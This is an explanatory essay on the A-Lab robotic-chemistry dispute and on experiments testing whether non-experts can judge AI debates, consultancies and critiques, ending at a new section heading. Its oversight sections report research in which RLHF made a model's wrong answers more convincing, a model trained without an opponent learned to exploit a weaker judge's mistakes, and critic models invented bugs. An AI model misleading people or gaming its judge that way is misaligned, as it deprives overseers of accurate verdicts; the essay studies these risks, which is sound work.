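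Szymanski and colleagues wrote in the abstract that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds, and a figure caption describes all 58 targets as new. But in the methods section they wrote that they had later found earlier reports of a small number of the targets and believed only 52 of the 58 to be unreported. A referee who knew no chemistry could have noticed this inconsistency and asked for a more modest abstract.

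A referee can recommend a paper without endorsing every claim in it. One may have thought that a laboratory able to plan and run its own experiments was worth publishing whatever it made, much as Latturner told Chemistry World. The editors are harder to excuse on novelty, because they had Palgrave's letter by early December 2023 and "novel" stayed in the title until January 2026.

### Reporters and readers in machine learning

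Merchant and Cubuk, who wrote DeepMind's announcement, are also authors of the A-Lab paper, in which Szymanski and colleagues credit them with applying DeepMind's data to filter the targets. In the announcement, released on the day of publication, they wrote that the Berkeley laboratory had synthesised more than 41 new materials. A reporter could have taken this for independent support, but comparing the two author lists would have shown the connection.

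A reporter could also have typed the formulas into a search engine. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the corrected paper by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, cites a 2008 article and a 2022 article whose titles contain the formulas of two A-Lab products, K₄MgFe₃(PO₄)₅ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ respectively. Both products may be among the six targets the team had already conceded. A reporter who found the 2008 article would not have known how to interpret it, because iron and magnesium are scattered over the same positions in its compound but not in A-Lab's target.

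VentureBeat, 404 Media and Chemistry World relied on chemists instead and gave no verdicts of their own on particular compounds. Chemistry World did the most useful thing by asking Latturner, who belonged to neither side.

Readers in machine learning did not know the chemistry but could judge the software. The program that fitted the diffraction patterns learned by trial and error. Szymanski and colleagues report that they trained it on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and rewarded it for reducing the statistical mismatch between the calculated and measured curves. They tested it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, and it recovered roughly the right proportions, 56 and 44 per cent.

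A machine-learning specialist could object to this without knowing any crystallography. The test used two simple compounds, while A-Lab's targets contained 33 elements in total. Each test compound has only one metal, so the test could not show whether the program would notice two metals sharing positions. The reward was also for improving the kind of statistic that Leeman and colleagues warn against relying on. Whether anyone raised these points in 2023 is unclear. The AI papers that now treat A-Lab as a lesson in narrowing claims date from 2026, when the critique was already available, so they are weak evidence of what such specialists would have concluded without it.

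### Readers in chemistry

The chemists who judged the dispute were experts, whereas debate and sandwiching assume non-expert judges. Schoop was able to check Palgrave's posts, and joined him after reading them. Latturner could see for herself that many of A-Lab's patterns were identical.

The referees for the critique also presumably knew the subject. The critics posted *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024) as a preprint on 8 January, with a notice that it had not been peer reviewed, and *PRX Energy* published it 59 days later. Until then, a reader who relied on peer review would have sided with A-Lab. Afterwards, peer review could not settle the dispute, because one journal's referees had passed the claim that 41 compounds were novel and another's had passed the claim that none was.

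Expertise in diffraction was not enough either, because whether a compound is new depends on what other chemists have published. A crystallographer who could perfectly fit the diffraction pattern of the lead tin antimony oxide might not know that somebody had made a version of it in 1986. The earlier reports that the A-Lab team eventually listed go back to 1975 and include articles in German and French. For two of the products, Szymanski and colleagues note that they could not obtain the original paper and relied on its database entry.

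### The correction of January 2026

*Nature* published the correction more than two years after the original paper. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged concerns about whether diffraction had identified the compounds unambiguously and about the compounds' novelty. They largely conceded the concern about novelty but mostly defended their identifications.

The changes were as follows:

- The title now refers to the accelerated synthesis of "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones.
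- The team restated the novelty claim as meaning new to the platform, not necessarily new to science.
- The team re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and upheld 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes. It judged the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone and removed them from the total.
- The team removed a zinc chromium iron oxide, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had mistakenly included it.

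The last change explains why there were 40 successes to re-analyse rather than 41. It also follows from the restated claim, because if "new" means absent from the training data, this compound was the one that was not new. With 57 targets left, A-Lab's success rate falls from 71 per cent to 63 per cent (36 out of 57).

These 36 compounds overlap with the critics' 36, but the lists differ. The critics' list consists of the products that the team had originally classed as full successes, including Mg₃NiO₄, which the researchers finished by hand. The correction's list contains the platform's own successes that remained after the re-analysis, without the hand-finished compounds. Because both lists have 36 entries, a reader could easily conclude that the team had cleared exactly the compounds that the critics had disputed.

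Szymanski and colleagues described the original novelty claims as "subject to misinterpretation", which is too lenient. The team's 2023 screen against text-mined publications fits the later explanation, because the team had trained its algorithms on recipes from the same kind of collection. But its screen against a standard handbook makes sense only if the team was looking for compounds that nobody had made. The 2023 article also stated flatly that the targets "have no experimental reports".

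The reviewers who assessed the re-analysis were probably the most expert judges in the dispute. *Nature* did not name them, but their task was to assess powder diffraction data, which is work for specialists. They checked the team's new fits. The notice does not state whether they also saw the critics' alternative fits, and it reports no ruling from them on novelty. This stage was closer to ordinary peer review than to a debate before a weaker judge.

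Palgrave, Schoop and their co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to the correction.

### What the team found in the literature

The updated supplement contains better evidence about novelty than the notice does. Szymanski and colleagues searched for earlier reports of each target or a related material and found one for 44 of the 57 targets. In 2023 they had written that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had none.

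Some of the 44 are loose matches, but many are close. For one potassium manganese oxide, the nearest reported materials contain different proportions of potassium, and one also contains water. K₄MgFe₃(PO₄)₅, by contrast, has exactly the formula of a compound reported in 2008. For about half of the 38 products with an earlier report, the team's notes describe different elements sharing positions, as the critics had said. For 30 of the 38, the team cites an ICSD record, although it had chosen its targets because the Materials Project marked them as absent from that database. The records usually describe a disordered crystal or a slightly different composition, so the computed, ordered version still looked unreported.

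The same list shows where A-Lab succeeded. Counting as "made" the 42 products that remain from the original 43 gives the following table:

| | Earlier report of the target or a relative | No earlier report found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| Not made | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 44 | 13 | 57 |

A-Lab reported success with 86 per cent of the targets that had an earlier report and 31 per cent of those that did not. The notice does not name the four inconclusive compounds, but even if all four had an earlier report, the success rate for that group would still be 77 per cent.

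This makes it unlikely that the software found the target in every powder, since its success rate would then have been about the same in both columns. Something real was forming in the furnaces, at least more often when chemists had already made something similar. But the critics' explanation would also account for this pattern. If heating the ingredients gives a known disordered compound that shares most of its peaks with the ordered target, the software will report success wherever such a compound exists.

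The table weakens the original claim whichever explanation is right. The best evidence that A-Lab could make new compounds would come from the 13 targets with no earlier report, and it made at most four of those. One of the four is the calcium nickel phosphate. The critics wanted evidence that any calcium had entered its crystal, and the team itself thinks the compound probably belongs to a known family.

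### Can both sides be right?

The critics concluded that A-Lab had made nothing new. The correction upholds 36 identifications but no longer claims that the products are new to science. Both conclusions can be true for many of the compounds, because A-Lab could have correctly identified a compound that was already known.

The sodium potassium titanium phosphate KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ is an easy example. Szymanski and colleagues cite a 1991 paper that examined material of almost exactly this composition with neutrons and X-rays and found the sodium and potassium mostly or completely ordered. If A-Lab made this compound, it identified its product correctly, but the compound had been known for more than 30 years.

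In the 2023 methods section, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that when they suspected disorder, they still counted a synthesis as successful if the disordered version kept the target's crystal structure and overall composition. Under that rule, a robot meant to make an ordered crystal succeeds even if it makes the well-known disordered version. The critics would count this as a failure, because only the ordered crystal might have been new.

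The correction does not state which rule the re-analysis used, but judging by the numbers, it seems to have been the first. The critics named at least six products in which ordering would barely change the pattern. If the team had required evidence of ordering, those products alone should have produced more than four inconclusive results, unless the team disagreed with the critics about them.

In a case like Mg₃NiO₄, the two sides disagree about little. The team's supplement lists the target with the symmetry of the ordered crystal and describes the product as a "pure phase". Another table in it cites a 1992 study of magnesium nickel oxides in which the two metals are mixed at random, over a range of compositions that includes three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The critics would agree that the powder was a pure phase, but would identify it as the disordered one from the 1992 study.

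But some of the disagreement is about what was in the crucible, which a change of wording can't resolve. For the barium zirconium tin oxide, the critics' fit contained two known barium compounds and two unreacted starting materials. The team cites a 1996 report of a solid solution with the target's composition. If the powder was a single solid solution, the critics' fit was wrong and the platform had succeeded by the team's rule. The platform was wrong if the powder was a mixture of separate grains, because A-Lab had then not made the target even in its disordered form. Unless this is one of the four compounds set aside as inconclusive, the two sides contradict each other.

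The poor fits are a less serious conflict than they look. The critics counted 18 of the 36 products as having fits too poor to identify the sample. They were objecting to the evidence, and a poor fit to a good measurement can be improved. The A-Lab team had the original data and instrument settings, so careful refitting in 2025 could have produced convincing fits for some of those compounds even if the critics were right in 2024.

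### Scoring the judges without an agreed answer

To find out whether the judges chose well, an examiner would need correct answers to mark them against, as in a sandwiching experiment. The dispute has produced three possible sets. Consider two readers in December 2023, one who believed every claim about A-Lab's products and one who believed none of them:

| Source of the correct answers | Question | Believed everything | Believed nothing |
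|---|---|---|---|
| The critics, 2024 | Is the product a new material? | 0 of 43 | 43 of 43 |
| The correction, 2026 | Did the platform make its target? | 36 of 36, leaving out the four inconclusive | 0 of 36 |
| The team's literature list, 2026 | Is there no earlier report of the target or a relative? | 4 of 42 | 38 of 42 |

The same reader gets full marks or none depending on who writes the questions. Neither of these readers has used any judgment, so a score from any single row would reflect the question more than the reader.

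There are also reasons to distrust each set of answers. The critics and the team were both parties to the dispute. The critics worked from traced graphs, and the team was judging its own work. Independent reviewers checked the re-analysis, which counts in its favour, but *PRX Energy*'s referees had also checked the critique. The literature list is the least biased of the three, since the team had no incentive to find reports that undermined its original claim, but it includes a close relative as if it were the same compound.

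An examiner would do better to ask about novelty and identification separately. The two sides now agree closely enough on novelty to supply usable answers for most of the compounds. The team no longer claims that the compounds are new to science, and its list of earlier reports largely supports the critics. The examiner would have to leave out the four compounds with no earlier report or have someone search for them again.

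There is no agreed answer on identification, and more argument over the same patterns is unlikely to produce one. The correction describes a new analysis of the old diffraction data, not new measurements. The A-Lab team accepts that X-ray diffraction is not enough for the four inconclusive compounds. If the powders still exist, somebody could measure them with neutrons, which can often distinguish neighbouring elements that X-rays cannot, or check under an electron microscope whether the metals are in the same grains. The team used an electron microscope on one of its failed syntheses, the calcium chromium phosphate, and found much less phosphorus than the recipe called for.

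Until then, only some of the judges' decisions can be called right or wrong with any confidence. *Nature*'s referees and editors accepted the word "novel", which the A-Lab team has since withdrawn, so they were wrong on that point by either side's standard. VentureBeat's conclusion that AI was not ready to work alone answers neither question. Latturner's judgment has held up best. She thought that the work deserved publication, and that many of the supposedly different products were variants of the same compound.

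## Experiments on non-experts who judge expert arguments

Nobody can say whether most of the verdicts in the A-Lab dispute were correct, because the two sides never agreed on what the robots had made. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they already know and counting how often non-experts choose correctly after hearing experts argue. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. The adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50 per cent.

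### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online to judge claims about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one of them true, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges knew less about the subject than the model did, much like a newspaper reader who knows no chemistry, but the researchers hid nothing from them. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

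Judges picked a statement before the debate and again after it, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (53 of 92 people). In the consultancy group, where judges questioned a single Claude adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent (39 of 80), which is no real change. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With so few people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the debate group's final accuracy is not clearly above 50 per cent or above the consultancy group's.

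Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers, as Irving and colleagues had suggested, and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups were right 45.8 per cent of the time before a debate and 65.3 per cent after it. Judges who discussed the question in small groups did no better afterwards, scoring 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about it and half were sceptical. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either of them. The judges' accuracy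 rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage was about 15 points for the mainstream judges. For the sceptics it was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

In this study's consultancy sessions, a single expert argued to a judge without an opponent. In 140 of them, the consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, and only 49.3 per cent of those judges kept it. In another 83, the consultant correctly argued against a wrong first answer, and 74.7 per cent of the judges switched to the right one. True arguments were therefore more persuasive than false ones even without an opponent. Adding an opponent gave some protection against false arguments, as mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates.

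A persuasive style can sway judges even when an opponent argues back. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories. Each of 369 people judged one debate without reading the story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on what the judge had heard early on. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

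Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the other. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of what a deliberate attempt can achieve, not of how much style usually matters. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it less often than the others did, 48 per cent of the time compared with 63 per cent.

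These judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may just have been harder. Accuracy over all the debates was only a little better than guessing. Judges who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons, such as motive or opportunity. Telling people to look at physical evidence might not help, though, because the better judges may be the ones who look at it anyway.

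### Earlier experiments with hidden stories

Most earlier experiments used QuALITY, the collection of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help other people, who had not read the whole passage, answer the question. The group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people again did about as well with the arguments as without them.

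Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate helped judges who could not read the story at all. The debaters could read it, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. With human experts, the judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies, so the advantage of debate disappeared. The comparison between the human debates and consultancies is not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began.

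Part of the difference arises because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4. Judges were wrong more often, 26 per cent of the time, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

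In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved the debates by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and using a model to pick the most persuasive. Human judges who saw only the arguments and the verified quotations were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after consultancy, compared with 60 per cent for judges with no help. The judges were better prepared than most newspaper readers, because the researchers had trained 30 people, kept 21 of them and run five weeks of practice rounds before collecting the 953 judgements in the final test.

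The main results with human judges are below. Michael and colleagues did not test their judges without help, but the judges nearly always began by rating the two answers about equally likely.

| Study | Subject | Who argued | Without help, per cent | After one adviser, per cent | After a debate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 (adviser group), 41.3 (debate group) | 48.8 | 57.6 |
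| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 61.4 (adviser sessions), 63.2 (debate sessions) | 60.0 | 70.1 |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | People | About 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4 | About 50 | 80 | 78 |

Judges' confidence after a debate was some guide to whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of verdicts remained, and 94 per cent of those were correct. Carro and colleagues applied the same cut-off, and accuracy rose from 61 to 74 per cent. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95 per cent sure were still overconfident, and were right 88 per cent of the time.

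### What an opponent adds

Unlike consultancy, a debate gives the judge arguments for both answers and each side's replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested the effect of each, with a language model as the judge. On harder questions, the judge was right 56.7 per cent of the time after hearing one consultant, 62.0 per cent after hearing two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 65.7 per cent after a debate. On easier questions, the figures were 73.5, 82.2 and 82.5 per cent. Hearing both sides therefore produced most of the gain, and the replies added a few points only on the harder questions.

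That is a smaller role than replies have in the theory of debate, where they narrow a dispute until the judge has only one small step to check. None of these experiments forced the debaters to do this. As Khan and colleagues point out, their judges read the whole transcript and decided which side had the better case. The experiments therefore test the original proposal more loosely, but they more closely resemble public arguments such as the one about A-Lab.

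Consultancy is also an easy standard to beat, because few real advisers argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models in place of human judges and extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. The results are much closer when the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right (open consultancy). *Confirmation bias* found that open consultancy is hard to beat reliably. Even participants who read arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent, slightly less than if they had always believed the model.

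Reading both arguments made those participants less inclined to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. In 72 conversations, the model first gave the wrong answer but participants reached the right one. In 40 of these, they noticed contradictions in the model's answers, pieced the right answer together by questioning the model in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model itself switched to the right answer.

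### Quotations, hidden texts and missing skills

Verified quotations appear to help a judge more than the arguments around them. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the experts' arguments, because an expert defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Some explanation from the experts is still useful to a person, but in this test any free text helped the side that was wrong.

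In consultancy, the judge sees only the quotations that one expert chooses to show. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in the human sessions. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence but may also miss it. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence in the story.

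Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct. They also doubt whether a system in which debaters quote from one short story would work as well for a scientific question, where they might need to quote a whole literature. The argument over whether A-Lab's compounds were new faced this difficulty, because it rested on journal articles that few readers could find and fewer could interpret.

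Verified quotations work best when the judge lacks only information, such as the text of a story. Seeing the line of code that contains a bug helps much less if the judge cannot read code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, summarises the mostly negative findings of a 2024 experiment by David Rein in which language models debated about code before judges with no coding experience.

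Experiments with language models as judges have had similar results. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton's group found that when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues also summarise *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' own experiments with model judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

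A newspaper reader following the A-Lab dispute lacked both information and skill. The reader didn't know the dates of earlier publications, but a quotation could supply them. Judging whether a calculated curve was close enough to a measured one took skill, and a reader without it was more like Rein's judges than like someone who had not read a short story.

### Length and number of turns

More argument did not reliably make judges more accurate. A second round did not help the readers in Parrish and colleagues' experiments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also found no difference between one-turn and two-turn debates, with a model as the judge. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds before model judges. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, but weaker judges got worse after the second round, perhaps because they could not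 keep track of the argument. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy either.

Judges can also stop too early. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to end a session, with a small penalty for each extra round. In a third of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or right after switching sides, so the other side had no chance to reply. They suggest requiring one more round in both situations. Successful debates were still short. They averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed about 3.5 per cent of the story, compared with 4 rounds and 5.8 per cent for consultancies, so which parts of the story the judge saw evidently mattered more than how much of it.

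Length alone can mislead judges. In a tournament run by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo preferred debaters who wrote longer arguments, so the researchers capped each transcript at 900 words for the main experiments. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of rewriting on people. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from the other three or from zero.

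### Critique without a reply

Model-written critiques are simpler than a debate because a model points out possible flaws in a piece of work and a person judges them, with nobody defending the work. *FindTheFlaws* reports that Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people who read a model's critiques of a summary identified about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reported similar help with computer code. Its critic models also reported bugs that did not exist, a serious drawback when the reader cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one.

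*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people assess a model's answers to mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, and then a model's critiques of such answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 46.1 per cent of the questions correctly. People were right 53.1 per cent of the time when they assessed its answers and 56.3 per cent when they assessed critiques of the answers. The critiques themselves were right 47.7 per cent of the time. People did no better than the model when they answered the questions directly, so assessing an answer was easier than producing one. But an error rate above 40 per cent is still high, and the model was much weaker than the leading ones.

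Finding more flaws also does not guarantee the right verdict. Critiques of good work usually contain some objections, so a reader who counts objections will mark good work down. A reader persuaded by Leeman and colleagues' table of errors could not tell from it how many errors an equally determined critic would have found in an ordinary paper. An experiment could give readers critiques of both sound and flawed work and measure how often they reach the right verdict.

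### When the persuader gets better

One-sided arguments become more dangerous as advisers become more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model to give answers that people rate highly, could make its wrong answers more convincing. Khan and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training. Model judges became less accurate when the researchers selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, but more accurate when they did the same for debaters, because debaters defending the right answer gained more persuasiveness than their opponents did.

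*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than humans. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and they were offered cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems remained more persuasive when the experts chose their issues and researched them beforehand, and even after the experts had practised against the AI that had beaten them. Coached experts drew level only when the researchers made the AI reply at human speed and length. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly.

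Those experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested models arguing for both true and false claims. When people were unsure of their answer, the models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. The truth had an advantage mainly with people who were already confident in it, and that advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones. But 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The researchers suggest that the truth's advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

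That suggestion does not contradict the finding that better debaters help judges, because these persuaders had no opponent. An opponent can also help during training. In the mathematics experiment from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained without an opponent soon learned to exploit the weaker judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against the model, under rules that also restricted the critic, the judge stayed accurate throughout training.

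### Known answers and short sessions

Nearly all of these judges spent minutes on a question, while the A-Lab dispute ran for more than two years. A session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, and Liu and colleagues planned for 15, including the questionnaires. Nobody can search the literature for a 1986 paper or remeasure a powder in that time, and Liu and colleagues did not let their debaters introduce new evidence in the final speeches. A long dispute can produce evidence that neither side had at the start, but it also gives people time to stop paying attention. Liu and colleagues' participants could not vote until they had marked every speech as read, but nobody judging A-Lab had to read both sides.

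An experimenter also tells judges that exactly one of two answers is right. A reader of the A-Lab paper faced 43 claims, and for some of them the best answer was that the evidence was inconclusive. Debaters in an experiment have to defend whichever answer the researchers give them, so a judge learns nothing from the fact that someone is arguing the other side. Palgrave chose to object, so a reader could count his objection as evidence without following any of his arguments.

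The experiments' answer keys are not perfect. Faulty questions contributed to 13 per cent of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, and no subject expert checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote. Researchers reduce this problem by choosing questions that informed people agree about. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions for which every reader with unlimited time had picked the same answer. This rule would have excluded the question of what A-Lab made.

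## Why some critiques convinced non-experts and others did not

No survey of the two papers' readers appears to exist, so we don't know how many minds the critiques changed. We can still list the reasons readers had for siding with the critics and ask which were good.

### Goldman's novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or does not trust the ones he has, and cannot become an expert before he has to decide. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had written that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought that a novice could sometimes have good reasons to trust one expert more than the other, and he listed five kinds of evidence:

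- the arguments the experts make for their own views and against each other's
- the agreement of other experts
- the appraisals of people who know the field, including credentials
- signs that an expert has an interest or a bias
- the experts' track records

An expert's argument is of limited help to novices because it mixes exoteric statements, which they can check, with esoteric statements, which they cannot. For example, "the published curve has no peak at 21 degrees" is exoteric, while "an ordered crystal would have a peak there" is esoteric. To accept a conclusion directly from an argument, novices have to know both that the premises are true and that the premises support the conclusion, and they rarely know both.

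A novice may still learn something from how the argument goes. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and he fails to rebut any of hers. Goldman thinks a novice who cannot follow any of the rebuttals can reasonably infer that she knows more. He is much more cautious about quick and fluent answers, because trained debaters and coached witnesses give those too.

The agreement of other experts counts only if they might have disagreed. Suppose a reader thinks a paper's main claim is as likely to be false as true. She also thinks that Ann, a chemist, would object to it 90 per cent of the time if it were false and 30 per cent of the time if it were true. When Ann objects, the odds that the claim is false rise from 1:1 to 3:1. Then Ben agrees with Ann. The reader should multiply the odds by

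P(Ben agrees | Ann objects, claim false) / P(Ben agrees | Ann objects, claim true).

If Ben agrees with everything Ann says, he would agree whether she is right or wrong, so the odds that the claim is false stay at 3:1. The same is true if he agrees only 40 per cent of the time, as long as he is equally likely to agree when she is right and when she is wrong. If Ben checks the data himself, and would agree 80 per cent of the time when Ann is right and 20 per cent when she is wrong, his agreement raises the odds to 12:1 and the probability that the claim is false from 75 to about 92 per cent.

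Goldman concluded that a novice should not simply side with the larger camp. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

Some philosophers have defended counting experts. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who doesn't know how experts influence one another may assume by default that they are independent. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from the same few colleagues. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that relying on the number of experts who agree is often a bad idea, but denies that their agreement must always be independent to count as evidence. He argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and finds his examples, such as a guru with slavish followers, unconvincing. One possible difficulty for Goldman is that people choose whom to follow. If Ben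 follows Ann because she has usually been right, his agreement is some evidence that Ann is reliable. The formula can allow for this, since Ben would then be more likely to agree when Ann is right, but a novice who dismissed Ben as a mere follower would be making a mistake.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more radical. It describes two ways to choose between experts, assessing the issue or assessing the people, and calls the first extremely unpromising because training gives experts such an advantage. This is true of most of the A-Lab critique, but a few of its steps needed no training, so readers could assess those themselves instead of relying on trust.

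### What readers had to go on

On the day of publication, credentials all favored the original claims. Once qualified critics had a peer-reviewed paper of their own, a reader could tell from credentials that the dispute was serious but not who was right.

Both sides had interests that were easy to see, so discounting their claims for bias gave non-experts little help in deciding whom to believe. Goldman cites research by Friedberg and colleagues, who found that, among studies of new cancer drugs, 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader could reasonably discount DeepMind's announcement for the same reason. But chemists who make compounds by hand also have something to lose if robots can do it, and Goldman warns that a whole field may share a bias that outsiders find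 hard to detect.

Track records should be the best evidence, and Goldman explains how novices could get them. In 2000, novices could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right demonstrates expertise even to people who have none. A-Lab provides one similar case. In 2023 Palgrave said that some of its compounds were already known, and in 2026 anyone could see that "novel" had been removed from the paper's title. That is a reason to listen to Palgrave next time, but readers in 2023 did not have it. The success they were most likely to have heard of was DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and its record is little guide to whether terbium and samarium mix in a crystal.

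The agreement of other chemists was probably the best evidence a lay reader had. The critique had seven authors, but they worked on one analysis together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate opinions would be. Susan Latturner's opinion counts for more because she looked at the patterns herself and disagreed with Palgrave about whether the work deserved a place in a leading journal. Someone merely following him would have been less likely to disagree.

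There is good evidence that the arguments convinced Schoop and Latturner, because both examined the claims before agreeing. With nearly everyone else, nobody can tell whether they were convinced by the arguments or deferred to the critics. Palgrave's posts presented a plot along with his profession and his confidence, so a reader who came to doubt A-Lab may have noticed the unexplained peaks or may have trusted him because he is a crystallographer. Readers of 404 Media were given the critics' conclusion without the arguments, so they could only defer.

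An experiment could separate the effect of Palgrave's plots from the effect of his reputation. One group would see the plots without his name, a second would see his name and verdict without the plots, a third would see both, and a fourth would see only the original paper. Half of the plots would have to come from sound analyses, because otherwise readers who reject everything would look the same as readers who follow the argument.

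### Flaws that a layperson can see

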